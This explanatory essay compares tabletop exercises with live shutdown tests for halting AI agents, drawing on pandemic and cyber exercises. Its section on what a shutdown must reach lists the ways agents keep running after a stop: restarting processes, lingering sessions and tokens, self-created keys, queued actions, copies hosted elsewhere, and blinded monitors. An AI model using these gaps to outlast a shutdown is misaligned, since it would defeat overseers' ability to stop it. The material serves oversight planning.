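# Tabletop simulations and live shutdown tests: what each can show about stopping AI systems

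## What is a tabletop exercise, and what is a live shutdown test?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people say what they would do in a scripted emergency, without operating any equipment. A live shutdown test is a planned trial in which operators trigger the real stop mechanism on a running system and measure what happens. The stop mechanism is the technical means of halting the system, such as a circuit breaker on a power line, a revoked password, or a server that rejects further requests. Companies that run AI systems can use both to prepare for having to shut one down. The two produce different evidence, and it is easy to mistake a good discussion for proof that the stop mechanism works.

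A hypothetical company runs 4,000 AI agents. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running code, sending email or changing records in a database. One afternoon the agents start sending data to an outside address that nobody at the company recognises, and the company wants to stop all 4,000.

In the tabletop version, eight managers sit in a conference room and a facilitator reads out the news. The head of security says she would order a stop. The infrastructure lead says his team would revoke the agents' credentials (the keys and passwords that let them into other systems), which would take about ten minutes. The facilitator then announces that the agents have stopped and asks what the company will tell its customers. The company gets notes and, later, an after-action report, which is a written account of what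 an exercise or incident revealed and what needs correcting. The report might record that the head of security and the chief technology officer each believed the order was theirs to give. That would be a real finding, made with little effort, but the exercise did not test the ten-minute estimate, which came from someone who has never timed the process.

In the live version, the same order goes out at a scheduled hour, and an engineer revokes the credentials of a running fleet while monitoring software counts the active agents every second. Suppose 3,960 stop within two minutes, but 40 keep running for most of an hour because they logged in to a database just before the revocation and it rechecks logins only once an hour. Nobody in the conference room knew about the hourly check. The company now has time-stamped logs, a stopping time and a list of 40 exceptions. It has learned very little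 about who would have had the nerve to give the order, because the test was scheduled weeks ahead.

### Seven kinds of exercise

Much of the American vocabulary for such events comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the US government's disaster agency. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) sets out seven types of exercise for governments, companies and charities. The programme is still running, and the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) requests public comment on its documentation.

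Four of the types consist of discussion. In a seminar, presenters explain a plan or a set of legal powers, and participants mostly listen. In a workshop, the group has to produce something, such as a written shutdown procedure or an agreement between two agencies to help each other. A tabletop exercise adds a scenario and a list of problems to work through, and FEMA wants facilitators to remind everyone that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". A game has rules, often involves two or more teams, and uses no actual resources. The players' decisions have consequences, which the designers either script beforehand or decide during play.

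Drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises involve what FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* calls actual reaction to the scenario, such as opening communications or mobilising personnel. A drill covers a single function, usually within one organisation, and evaluators measure the result against an established standard. A functional exercise puts managers and their staffs under real-time pressure, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. Crimson Contagion, the US government's 2019 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, was a functional exercise. A full-scale exercise actually moves people and equipment, often across several agencies, and is typically the most complex and expensive of the seven exercise types.

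FEMA sensibly advises that an organisation can review a new plan through discussion, but should have its responders carry out the plan to find out whether they can. Its example of a well-made objective is for city staff to issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification. A discussion can show whether the staff know the procedure, but they have to be timed carrying it out to show whether they can meet the 15-minute limit. The same is true of an objective such as "Stop all 4,000 agents within five minutes".

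However, FEMA's scheme classifies events mainly by what people do. A company could run a large, costly exercise on an AI emergency, with every manager at the right desk, without anyone touching the machines.

### Exercising people and testing systems

In *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) reserve the word "test" for systems and their components, and use "exercise" for people and plans. They acknowledge that many people use the words interchangeably.

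A test, in their sense, uses quantifiable metrics to establish whether a system works in the conditions that a plan specifies, for example by cutting the system's power. They want the test to be as close to normal operations as possible and, where feasible, to use the same components that the organisation relies on every day. An exercise simulates an emergency outside the actual operational environment. A tabletop exercise typically takes two to eight hours in a classroom and deploys no equipment. Even in a functional exercise, on this definition, people perform their duties in a simulated environment.

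Their other example of a test is a call tree, in which each person who hears of an emergency telephones the next few on a list. The test is whether the calls finish within a set time. A call tree is made up largely of people, so it doesn't fit neatly into a split between people and machines. But as with pulling the plug, something real runs and somebody times it, and this seems the more useful part of the distinction.

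Grance and colleagues treat exercises and tests as complementary. Training usually comes first, then exercises, then tests, and each can expose faults in the others. For example, a component may fail its test because of poor training, a bad procedure or bad equipment.

Patel (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Operations Coordination*, sorted 78 after-action and case reports for the US National Academies to learn when health agencies should activate their emergency operations centres. Patel gave tabletop reports low priority as evidence because their findings rest on neither real experience nor simulation. The final analysis covered 64 reports, 16 on functional and full-scale exercises and 48 on real events. A tabletop report could still have been included if it raised a relevant theme that the others lacked, but none did. The themes the tabletops raised also appeared in reports of real events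 and larger exercises, so the participants had been worrying about real problems. Patel gave low priority to only five after-action reports of any kind, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

### The five links of a shutdown

A shutdown has five steps, and it can fail at any of them. A person or a monitoring system must detect the problem. Someone with stop authority, the recognised right to order a shutdown, must decide to use it. The order must reach whoever operates the shutdown mechanism, and the mechanism must work. Finally, someone must confirm that the system has stopped completely and stays stopped.

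The FEMA and NIST documents predate today's AI agents, but their definitions carry over fairly easily. In the table, "script" means the organisers supply the link as a piece of news, and "stipulation" means they declare how it turned out. A real demand is an unplanned event in which somebody actually needs the stop mechanism.

| Event | Detecting | Deciding | Conveying | Mechanism acting | Confirming |
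|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar or workshop | Talk | Talk | Talk | Talk | Talk |
| Tabletop exercise | Script | Talk | Talk | Stipulation | Stipulation |
| Game | Script | Real choices under game rules | Talk or simulation | Model or stipulation | Model or stipulation |
| Drill | Real if this is the function drilled | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Functional exercise | Mostly script | Real | Real, up to the last step | Simulation | Simulation |
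| Full-scale exercise | Mostly script | Real | Real | Real only if organisers include the mechanism | Same |
| Live shutdown test | Usually outside the test | Usually settled in advance | Real | Real | Real |
| Real demand | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real |

The functional exercise is the easiest type to mistake for a live test, because managers make decisions under time pressure and use real telephones. But FEMA describes a "simulation cell", a room of exercise staff who play every person and organisation that is not taking part. If the engineers who hold the credentials are not taking part, the managers' order to stop the agents goes to a member of the exercise staff, who reports that the credentials have been revoked. The managers have practised giving the order, but the agents have kept running because nobody revoked the credentials.

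A drill is a live shutdown test when engineers practice the stop itself on running agents and measure the result.

### Injects and stipulations

An inject is a scripted piece of news that organisers give participants to move an exercise forward. Grance and colleagues give the example of a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. In an AI exercise, the inject might be a phone call from a customer who has received strange emails from an agent.

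FEMA's larger exercises use a master list that gives each inject's time, sender, recipient and expected response. If a key response does not come, the staff can release a "contingency inject", a further prompt that gives the player another chance to meet the objective. Suppose the engineer on duty overlooks the first alert about the agents. Ten minutes later the staff send the customer's call, the engineer reacts, and the exercise continues as planned. This is reasonable when forty people are waiting in other rooms, but the finding that the first alert failed will be lost unless an evaluator writes it down.

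A stipulation is something the organisers declare to be true so that the exercise can continue. FEMA's nearest term is "assumptions and artificialities", which it puts on the agenda of the first planning meeting. Grance and colleagues want the participants' briefing to cover any artificialities. Exercises need stipulations because participants in a session on what to tell customers, for example, could otherwise spend their time arguing about whether the agents had really stopped.

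Grance and colleagues also advise organisers to keep the scenario short, because participants tend to dissect a long one, and to use a facilitator who can steer the discussion back to the objectives. This is good advice for an exercise about roles and responsibilities, but it has a drawback in a shutdown tabletop. The most useful participant may be the one who dissects the scenario by repeatedly asking whether revoking the credentials would actually stop the agents.

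A tabletop on AI shutdown normally scripts the detection and stipulates that the mechanism works. The result then carries no information on either. Write *W* for the hypothesis that the mechanism works and *R* for the report that comes out of the exercise. If the facilitator announces a successful stop whatever the true state of the machines, the report is equally likely either way:

P(*R* | *W*) = P(*R* | not *W*)

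By Bayes' rule, P(*W* | *R*) = P(*W*). A company that was 70% confident in its stop mechanism before the exercise should still be 70% confident afterwards, however well it went. The exercise also provides no evidence about whether the company can detect a problem, because somebody read the problem to the participants and would have done so even if the company's monitoring were broken.

A tabletop exercise can produce evidence about how a shutdown mechanism works if a participant already knows something about it. Suppose a database administrator mentions that her system rechecks logins only once an hour. Her remark is evidence that revoking access doesn't take effect at once, because she would have had no reason to make it otherwise. Sharing what one person knows and others don't is a large part of what tabletops are for, but they can't reveal a fault that nobody knows about.

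### What an AI shutdown has to reach

"Stop the agents" sounds like a single action, but it has at least five targets, and success against one can leave the rest untouched.

The most obvious is the set of running model instances, the copies of the model loaded on servers and answering requests. An operator can refuse new requests or kill the server processes. But large computing clusters commonly run software that restarts any process that dies, because a dead process is usually a sign of a fault. An operator who kills the processes therefore also has to stop that software from restarting them.

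Agent software is the program around the model that keeps track of the task and executes each action. It may run on different machines from the model, including a customer's own. When the model stops responding, the agent software may wait, try again, and resume the task once service returns. Some agent software can switch to another supplier's model. A script the agent has already launched can keep running without the model. Engineers can make agent software fail-closed, meaning it halts if the system controlling it breaks down, but they have to build that in beforehand.

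Credentials outlast a shutdown in less visible ways. Revoking a key blocks new logins, but sessions already open may continue, as with the 40 agents in the imagined test. Some services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. An agent with broad permissions may also have created more keys, which won't be on anyone's list unless someone has been logging new keys.

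Queued actions are actions an agent has scheduled for later, such as an email to be sent in the morning, a payment in tonight's batch, or a job due to run at midnight. They will go ahead even if every model and agent is switched off. Cancelling them can require access to systems that belong to the finance department or a supplier, whose staff may never have heard of the agents.

Stopping copies hosted elsewhere takes stop authority as well as engineering. A developer may offer the same model through several cloud companies, and customers may run it on their own hardware. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up), anyone may have a copy. A chief executive can order her own engineers to stop a server, but to stop someone else's server she needs a contract, a government order or the owner's goodwill. The NIST guidance by Grance and colleagues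 is of limited help here because it covers only events within a single organisation.

Confirmation has to cover all of these and come from a source that the shutdown has not disabled. If the monitoring system used the credentials that the engineer has just revoked, its dashboard will show no active agents whether or not any are running. Outgoing network traffic or the cloud provider's own usage records would be a better check. Somebody also has to check again after the retry timers and tokens have expired and the scheduled jobs have come due.

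## What did Event 201 and Crimson Contagion find, and what did COVID-19 then expose?

Event 201 and Crimson Contagion were American pandemic exercises held in 2019. Event 201 was a single morning's tabletop exercise for leaders from business, government and public health. Crimson Contagion was a series of four events that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran for officials and hospitals. Doctors diagnosed the first American case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, three months after Event 201 and five months after the last Crimson Contagion event, so we can compare what the participants found with what then went wrong. Neither exercise involved stopping a machine, but a pandemic response, like a shutdown, depends both on people giving and passing on orders and on working equipment. The two exercises tested the people far more than the equipment.

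### Event 201

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* web page is the organisers' own account of the exercise, which the centre hosted with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation at a New York hotel on 18 October 2019. The exercise lasted three and a half hours and had 15 players, an invited audience of nearly 130 and a public livestream. George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, took part, as did a deputy director of its American counterpart and executives from UPS, Lufthansa and Johnson & Johnson. The players watched pre-recorded news broadcasts and heard briefings from pretend staff, then discussed medical supplies, trade and travel, finance, and communications in turn.

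In the scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people on Brazilian pig farms. The designers modelled it largely on SARS, but made it spread more easily through people with mild symptoms. Air travellers carry it to Portugal, the United States and China, and in the first months cases double every week. No vaccine is possible in the first year. The scenario ends after 18 months, with 65 million people dead.

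The three hosts then issued seven recommendations:

- Governments and companies should plan how to use corporate resources, such as delivery networks, in a severe pandemic.
- They should enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and medicines.
- Countries and transport companies should keep travel and trade going.
- Governments should pay for more capacity to develop and rapidly manufacture vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests.
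- Businesses should lobby for better preparation.
- International organisations should give priority to limiting the economic damage.
- Governments and media companies should work out how to counter misinformation before the next pandemic.

These are policy proposals, which a well-informed group can reach through discussion. The organisers wanted to educate senior leaders and the public, and they distinguished Event 201 from exercises that test a particular organisation's protocols. Eric Toner, who led the exercise team, told Contagion, a trade publication, that the centre's exercises are "primarily educational tools". It would therefore be unfair to blame Event 201 for missing faulty equipment.

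Event 201 simulated a coronavirus pandemic, which led people to ask whether its organisers had foreseen COVID-19. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied on 24 January, in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), that the organisers had made no prediction and that the inputs to their model did not resemble the new virus. The coincidence is little reason to credit the exercise, because its seven recommendations would be much the same if the designers had chosen influenza.

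### The four events of Crimson Contagion

Only two of Crimson Contagion's four events were tabletop exercises, although the whole series is commonly called one. HHS completed the main record, the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), in January 2020 and released it that September in response to a freedom-of-information request.

| Date in 2019 | Type of event | Who took part |
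|---|---|---|
| 23–24 January | Tabletop exercise | HHS staff |
| 10 April | Tabletop exercise | Chicago, Illinois, HHS and regional federal agencies |
| 14–15 May | Seminar | The White House National Security Council, federal agencies, and the states and other jurisdictions due to join in August |
| 13–16 August | Functional exercise | About 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals, 74 local health departments and coalition regions, more than 100 private partners, and 15 tribal nations and pueblos |

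In August, staff opened more than 35 operations centres and worked in real time. They held the conference calls, filled in the forms and logged in to the computer systems they would use in an emergency. A simulation cell in Washington played the states, agencies and companies that were not taking part. The August exercise was not a tabletop, so its findings do not show what a tabletop can achieve.

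In the scenario, tourists in China caught a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and carried it home. The first American case appeared in Chicago. The exercise started 47 days after that case, when HHS had already declared a public health emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The government held some H7N9 vaccine, but it did not match the new strain and could serve only as a first, "priming" dose.

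### What the August exercise added

The findings on legal authority depended least on the functional format. Federal plans from 2017 and 2018 put HHS in charge of the response to an influenza pandemic, with FEMA, the disaster agency, coordinating support. But HHS had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay for their help. A 2003 presidential directive gave the coordinating role to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA. Participants were therefore unsure which agency was in charge. They also did not know whether a pandemic would qualify for federal disaster aid under the Stafford Act, or whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies produce medical supplies.

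Funding was just as uncertain. Participants put the cost of manufacturing vaccines at $6.2 billion, and HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic strain appeared. HHS would have to ask Congress for the money, which can take more than two months to arrive.

A lawyer and a budget officer could have found most of this by reading the statutes. HHS acknowledges that the confusion over the Stafford Act had come up earlier in the series. Discussion alone would also have established that the United States could not make enough vaccine, masks, needles or syringes, and that other countries would probably keep their own supplies.

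The functional exercise was far more informative about coordination. At a 90-minute tabletop before the August exercise, senior officials had agreed that HHS would work with FEMA to prepare briefing material for national leaders. At the May seminar, officials affirmed that HHS would produce a single brief for the National Security Council. Staff from HHS, FEMA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then designed a template for it over a series of meetings. On the first day of the August exercise, HHS sent its brief. On the second day, FEMA also sent one, in its normal format and to its normal disaster mailing list, with some different information. Senior officials did not know which brief to use.

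The officials' agreement had not changed FEMA's mailing list or its routine, and nobody noticed until the staff had to produce a brief. The matter had seemed settled after the May seminar because the officials had given the right answer twice and presumably meant it.

HHS learned much of what it reported about "situational assessment" (keeping track of what is happening) in the same way. HHS managed information requests in one computer system and FEMA in another, and the two could not exchange data. When a request reached the health desk in FEMA's national centre, someone copied it by hand into the HHS system, watched for a reply and copied the reply back. The people doing the copying found out how much it slowed them down, whereas a tabletop participant might only have mentioned that the agencies used different software.

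States had trouble getting answers. Some sent the Food and Drug Administration questions that belonged with the Department of Agriculture. Several requests for information went unanswered for the whole exercise, even after reminders and an intervention by the exercise staff. On the first day, HHS's regional office for New England asked for help with crisis standards of care, the rules for treating patients when there is not enough equipment or staff. The office had no reply by the end of the fourth day.

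States also had trouble requesting supplies. There was no standard form, so they wrote essays explaining what they wanted. When nobody acknowledged a request, they sent it again, and the duplicates added to the backlog. One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines and equipment. HHS refused based on its own assessment of conditions there, although the state believed it was already entitled to use the machines.

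Illinois and Chicago asked to redirect existing federal grants to the pandemic response. HHS and CDC agreed verbally to lift the restrictions on the grants for 30 days but did not put the agreement in writing, and Illinois and Chicago could not redirect the money without written approval.

The findings on public communication were mixed. CDC successfully used several channels to inform the public and emergency workers. But neither HHS nor CDC had contact details for many state press officers, so those officers missed the calls on which officials coordinated their messages. CDC recommended that schools delay opening for six weeks, but local districts often make that decision themselves, and differences between districts caused confusion. Chicago's health department roughly estimated that closing the city's schools would cost $40 million a week. States also realised that some children might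 have no source of hot meals other than school.

Other parts of the exercise worked. When the National Security Council called a virtual meeting at short notice, 24 of the 29 invited departments and agencies joined, with no significant technical problems. HHS and FEMA leaders met every day and outlined how their two chains of command should fit together. HHS deserves credit for a report that covers the successes and the embarrassments in similar detail.

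Some of the findings are less reliable than they look. HHS concedes that the exercise itself may have partly caused the confusion over conference calls, because by day 47 of a real pandemic the agencies would most likely have sorted out the details. It also attributes part of the states' lack of information to CDC not using all its usual systems.

HHS also changed its wording between drafts. In the October 2019 draft, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, it wrote that "some states" were unclear about how stockpile supplies would reach them. In the final version, it changed this to "the majority". Only three of the twelve states had raised the problem during the exercise, but nearly all twelve confirmed it at a meeting afterwards. The others may have been too busy to mention it earlier, or they may have readily agreed with a complaint that someone else had made. HHS softened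 its draft statement that the supply chain "cannot" meet global demand to "may not" in the final summary, but left "cannot" in the body of the report.

### The gaps that COVID-19 confirmed

Uncertainty over who was in charge became a problem during the pandemic. The plans put HHS in charge, but HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that FEMA took over on 19 March 2020, about two months after the first American diagnosis. Federal auditors later found that FEMA had not effectively managed the distribution of protective equipment, ventilators and other medical supplies. The states' unanswered requests in the August 2019 exercise had suggested such problems, although a different agency was now handling distribution and the causes may have been different.

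The warning about foreign supplies also held up. The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (October 2023) recommended that HHS reduce the risk of relying on foreign supply chains and just-in-time inventory when it buys for the stockpile. Participants in Crimson Contagion had described much the same weakness four years earlier.

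### The faulty test kits

CDC's first COVID-19 test failed for reasons that neither exercise had covered. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on 12 January 2020, and CDC began work on a test within days. On the day shipping began, CDC announced an initial 200 kits for American laboratories. Each kit could test 700 to 800 patient samples, for a total of 140,000 to 160,000. Before testing patient samples, each laboratory had to verify that its kit worked, which CDC expected to take a few days.

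Some of the laboratories could not get their kits to pass. CDC released a working version in late February, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). That was within two months of the genome's publication, which is quick for a new test. But public laboratories had lost several weeks at the start of an epidemic.

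The sources disagree about why CDC's first COVID-19 tests failed. Medical Xpress' *CDC internal investigation probes first batch of COVID-19 tests* (2021) summarises a paper by CDC's own investigators, who blamed false positives in control samples on both a flaw in the test's design and contamination of one component. The inspector general examined how CDC had organised the work and found that the lead laboratory had minimal resources, no policies and procedures for developing a test kit, and a gap in the oversight above it.

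According to that audit's title, these weaknesses led to the failure, but according to its summary, they only "may have contributed". The summary's wording seems right. The inspector general notes that an analysis by CDC scientists had not determined whether a process error or contamination was to blame, in a passage of the audit quoted by Dark Daily, a laboratory trade site. In any of these cases, the fault lay in the materials or in how the laboratory handled them. A tabletop participant in 2019 could not have known about it, because the kit did not exist yet.

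An exercise could still have caught the missing procedures if CDC's laboratory had designed, made and shipped a test for an invented virus, and outside laboratories had tried to use it. HHS describes nothing like this in its account of Crimson Contagion, and mentions diagnostics mainly among the goods that the government would struggle to buy.

The script also skipped the period when the test kits failed. The exercise opened on day 47, and in 2020 the 47th day after the first American diagnosis was 7 March. By then CDC had shipped the faulty kits, discovered the problem and released a replacement. Starting late was sensible, because officials can't practise coordinating a national response until there is a national outbreak. But the players automatically received maps of confirmed cases, so they couldn't discover that the country might be unable to confirm cases.

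The laboratories' verification step was itself a small live test. It used the real kit on real equipment, and it exposed the fault before those laboratories reported results to patients. CDC's own earlier checks were also a live test, and officials went ahead despite the warning they produced. KQED's *CDC Report* carries an account by NPR, the American public radio network, of an unpublished internal review, which found that CDC had used the wrong quality-control protocols and that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate but did not recall it.

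### The ventilators that did not work

The evidence on the ventilators comes from journalism, not an audit. In April 2020 the New York Times reported that 2,109 ventilators in the federal stockpile were unusable because maintenance had stopped. 24x7, a magazine for medical equipment technicians, reported that figure alongside the 10,000 ventilators that President Trump said the government was holding back for an expected surge. If the two groups are separate, as the article implies, about one ventilator in six was unusable.

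According to the Times article, reprinted by Eleven Myanmar, the maintenance contract expired at the end of the summer of 2019, and a dispute over who should get the next one kept the new company, Agiliti, from starting work until late January. HHS disclosed the number in response to the newspaper's questions, after state officials had complained that some of the ventilators they received did not work. The officials' complaints and the department's answer support each other, so the basic story is credible, although neither includes details of what was wrong with each machine.

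The contract lapsed at about the time of the August exercise, in which HHS and a state disagreed over who was entitled to ventilators. Both sides assumed the ventilators worked. Crimson Contagion's organisers had made no claim about the machines, but the assumption had the same effect as if they had written it into the scenario. The participants could learn a lot about the rules for allocating ventilators, but not whether the machines worked.

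Switching on a sample of the machines that August might not have helped much, however. If they were working until the contract ended, they would have passed, and the result would have been out of date by winter. HHS needed to repeat the check, or at least make sure someone was told when maintenance stopped.

A separate shortage, of ventilators, began with a contract the government signed in 2014. According to a July 2020 congressional report cited by the watchdog group American Oversight, the manufacturer was due to deliver new ventilators by November 2019, but the government granted extensions that pushed delivery back to 2021. No equipment test would have revealed the delay, because the ventilators had not arrived, but an official who had the contract could have raised it at any tabletop exercise.

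### Findings that came too late or led nowhere

The Crimson Contagion exercise ended in August, five months before the first American case. HHS had a draft report in October, the official in charge signed his covering letter on 9 December, and the final version is dated January 2020. Its main recommendations included a $10 billion contingency fund, which required action by Congress, and new policies on which agency leads, which required action by the White House. The government could not have put all of this in place by January, so it is a little harsh to say that it ignored the exercise.

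It had much longer to deal with the older problems. HHS created the series because the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had already shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies in which FEMA does not lead the response. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, published guidance on crisis standards of care in 2009 and 2012, yet some states and localities in the 2019 exercise still had no plan for them.

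Event 201's organisers had also run an earlier exercise, Clade X, in May 2018. Afterwards, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) called for a national plan to use all of the country's healthcare resources in a catastrophic pandemic. In an article on one of the centre's earlier mock pandemics, HeraldNet noted that many of the hard issues had remained unresolved through several administrations.

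The same finding can recur from one exercise to the next partly because an exercise produces a list of things for other people to do. In its recommendations, HHS generally names an agency but sets no deadline, and in many of them it asks only that the agency "consider" something. The official in charge urged participants to turn agreed solutions into written policies and procedures, but HHS had just reported that it could not give other departments orders.

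Even a real failure as large as that of CDC's COVID-19 test kits did not guarantee a quick repair. AI Analytics, a site that copies federal oversight records, lists several of the inspector general's recommendations on the kits as still open, including one for a single system to control laboratory documents across CDC. An open recommendation may be partly complete, and CDC told the auditors that it had already acted on some of their concerns.

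### Do health exercises improve later performance?

Neither Event 201 nor Crimson Contagion can show whether exercises make people respond better in a real emergency. HHS evaluated Crimson Contagion's August exercise with observers' logs, debriefings and feedback forms. These are reasonable ways to find problems, but they only record what happened in the exercise and what participants thought of it. Several states said they would use the findings to improve their pandemic plans, but that doesn't show that they did so, or that better plans would lead to a better response.

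Reviews of after-action reports have a related weakness. Patel's review for the US National Academies, for example, did not compare agencies that had run exercises with agencies that had not. After-action reports are also poorly suited to that comparison, because agencies often write their own and decide what counts as a success.

A stronger study would compare similar agencies with and without recent exercise experience, using the same measure in the same emergency. Crimson Contagion allows only an imperfect version of this comparison. Twelve states took part in August 2019 and 38 did not, and COVID-19 reached them all within months. But HHS did not choose the 12 at random, and states that join a four-day exercise may already have had stronger health departments. The virus also arrived in different places at different times, so the heavy early losses in New York, one of the 12, are weak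 evidence about whether the exercise helped. Random assignment would address the first problem, but a researcher would then have to wait for a suitable disaster.

The episode of the two briefs is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. Officials discussed the issue at a tabletop and confirmed their answer at a seminar, but got it wrong when they had to carry it out. This one case counts against relying on discussion alone, but it may be unrepresentative. The tabletops and the seminar could have prevented other mistakes in August, which evaluators could not record because they never happened.

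## What have cyber and AI tabletop exercises found?

Cyber exercises resemble an AI shutdown more closely than pandemic exercises do, because responding to a cyberattack often means deciding which computers to disconnect. Since 2024, several American organisations have also run exercises on emergencies involving AI. Participants found many problems with plans, contacts and approvals. In some of the AI exercises, they also doubted that anyone could shut down the systems that worried them, but the published accounts don't describe anyone trying to shut down a real system.

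### Cyber Storm 2020

Cyber Storm is a series of exercises in which government agencies and companies respond to an invented cyberattack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US computer networks and essential services, runs the series. CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2020) covers the seventh exercise, which took place in August 2020 after COVID-19 delayed it by three months.

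Like the August stage of Crimson Contagion, it was a functional exercise, not a tabletop. It had more than 2,000 players and observers from about 210 organisations, including over 30 federal departments and agencies, nine states and 12 foreign countries. Finance was the best-represented industry, with 65 institutions and related bodies. The players ranged from customer-service staff to security engineers, lawyers and senior executives.

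The attackers in the scenario targeted three services that the internet depends on. The Domain Name System turns a website's name into a numerical address. The Border Gateway Protocol finds a route to that address across separate networks. Certificate authorities vouch that the site is the real one. Two hostile states shared tools for abusing these services with criminal groups, who used them to steal data, intercept traffic and lock up files for ransom. Each organisation chose from eight storylines and adapted it to its own systems. In one, a company's programmers copied code from a decoy website without knowing that it would activate later. In another, the attackers sent a company's internet traffic through a hostile country.

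Over three days, the control team sent players more than 800 scripted injects by email and telephone, and improvised others in response to what the players did. The attacks were imaginary, and the organisers created mock news, social media and hackers' blogs to go with them, but the players handled real phone calls, had to track down approvals and faced the actual difficulties of working from home.

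CISA reports that players disconnected applications or shut down department networks to isolate the malicious software, then moved on to recovery. It gives no times for these disconnections and mentions none that failed. No real network had malicious software on it whose spread could be measured, so the exercise could show how an organisation decided to disconnect but very little about whether disconnecting would have contained the attack.

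It was much better at exposing problems between organisations. Players saw what looked like separate incidents, and could recognise a single campaign only by comparing notes. They scored each incident on a national severity scale, then realised that the whole attack probably deserved a higher score than its parts. The same could happen in an AI emergency if one developer's agents misbehave at 50 customers, because each customer may see a minor fault and none may see a reason to stop everything.

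Some federal and company players lost time because they did not know which government body to deal with. Several companies struggled to share information because they were managing the incident under legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. They had to work out approvals as they went. Others had settled in advance what they could share, with whom, and who had to approve it.

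With staff working remotely during the pandemic, several organisations also realised that they had no process for retrieving an infected computer and reinstalling its software, a finding the organisers could hardly have planned in 2019. They didn't have to collect a laptop to discover this, because a player who pictures the job in enough detail can notice that a step is missing.

Parts of the national response plan went unused because the exercise was too short. Senior officials held a first meeting of the group that coordinates the response to a major cyber incident and identified other partners who should join, but did not get as far as contacting them or meeting again. CISA also meant to hold a call to update companies on the attack, but other demands prevented it.

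CISA's process for reaching its findings probably favoured points that everyone could accept. Its planners combined surveys, observations and lessons submitted by participants. Most of each organisation's planners also served as controllers and evaluators, because the pandemic limited the staff available. Two weeks later, participants met to discuss and agree on the draft findings, then had several chances to edit the text. This would catch factual mistakes, but an organisation could also soften an account of its own poor performance. The public report omits the annexes written for each group of participants. The first of its five findings is that the exercise "raised awareness" of weaknesses in the internet, which is closer to praise for the exercise than to a gap in anyone's response.

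CISA reports that organisations that appointed an incident manager gathered information and made decisions faster than others, and that industries with established channels for sharing information coordinated more quickly. Both claims are plausible, and appointing an incident manager is easy. But CISA publishes no response times, and the organisations with incident managers may have been faster because their staff were more experienced.

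### The US tabletops on AI security incidents

CISA ran its first AI tabletop on 13 June 2024 with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with technology companies and other governments. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the exercise lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts from federal agencies and private companies.

Clayton Romans, an associate director of the partnership, told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that an AI incident could mean an attack on an AI system or an AI-created threat to another system. He wanted companies new to the field to agree on vocabulary with those CISA already worked with. A security engineer might hear "incident" and think of a break-in, whereas an AI developer might include a harmful answer from a model that nobody had attacked. They would waste time if they discovered this difference during an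 emergency.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives, three of which mention sharing information. The other is to examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, and a shutdown would most naturally come up under that objective.

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that can read customers' accounts and issue refunds. The facilitator announces that an attacker has taken control of it and asks what the company would do first. The company's engineer says her team would take the assistant offline, and the facilitator asks whom they would tell. This exchange meets the objective because everyone has heard the company's procedure. But, as in the imagined tabletop on 4,000 agents, the facilitator told participants about the problem, so the exercise didn't test whether they would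 detect it, and nobody timed the stop. The engineer may also have meant only that customers could no longer open the assistant, in which case refunds already in the queue might still go out. A good facilitator could ask her about that in five minutes.

According to CISA, participants in the second exercise "tested a draft" of its AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, a guide to how governments and companies should work together during such an incident. The tabletop involved no running system, but people reading a draft can still notice that a step has no owner, that two instructions conflict, or that a form asks for information no company would have on the first day.

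CISA also brought in critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their operations. They would have different concerns from a developer. A water company that lets an AI system schedule its pumps, for example, has to know what will run them once the AI is off, and it may resist a shutdown until it knows.

Before the playbook was published, CyberScoop described its subject as coordination. In terms of the five links, it could help one organisation pass a warning or a stop request to another, but whoever runs the system would still have to stop it. CISA's account of the series describes its aims but not its results, so an outsider cannot tell which instructions the participants found unworkable, or whether the 50 experts disagreed about anything important.

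### RAND's Infinite Potential games

RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, has run a much larger series of tabletop games called Infinite Potential. The games concern crises caused by advanced AI, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that on some definitions could do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND has combined its observations from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. In these games, players had to respond as AI advanced faster than governments could manage it. Technical control over AI might collapse, as might economic stability and the public's acceptance of its institutions.

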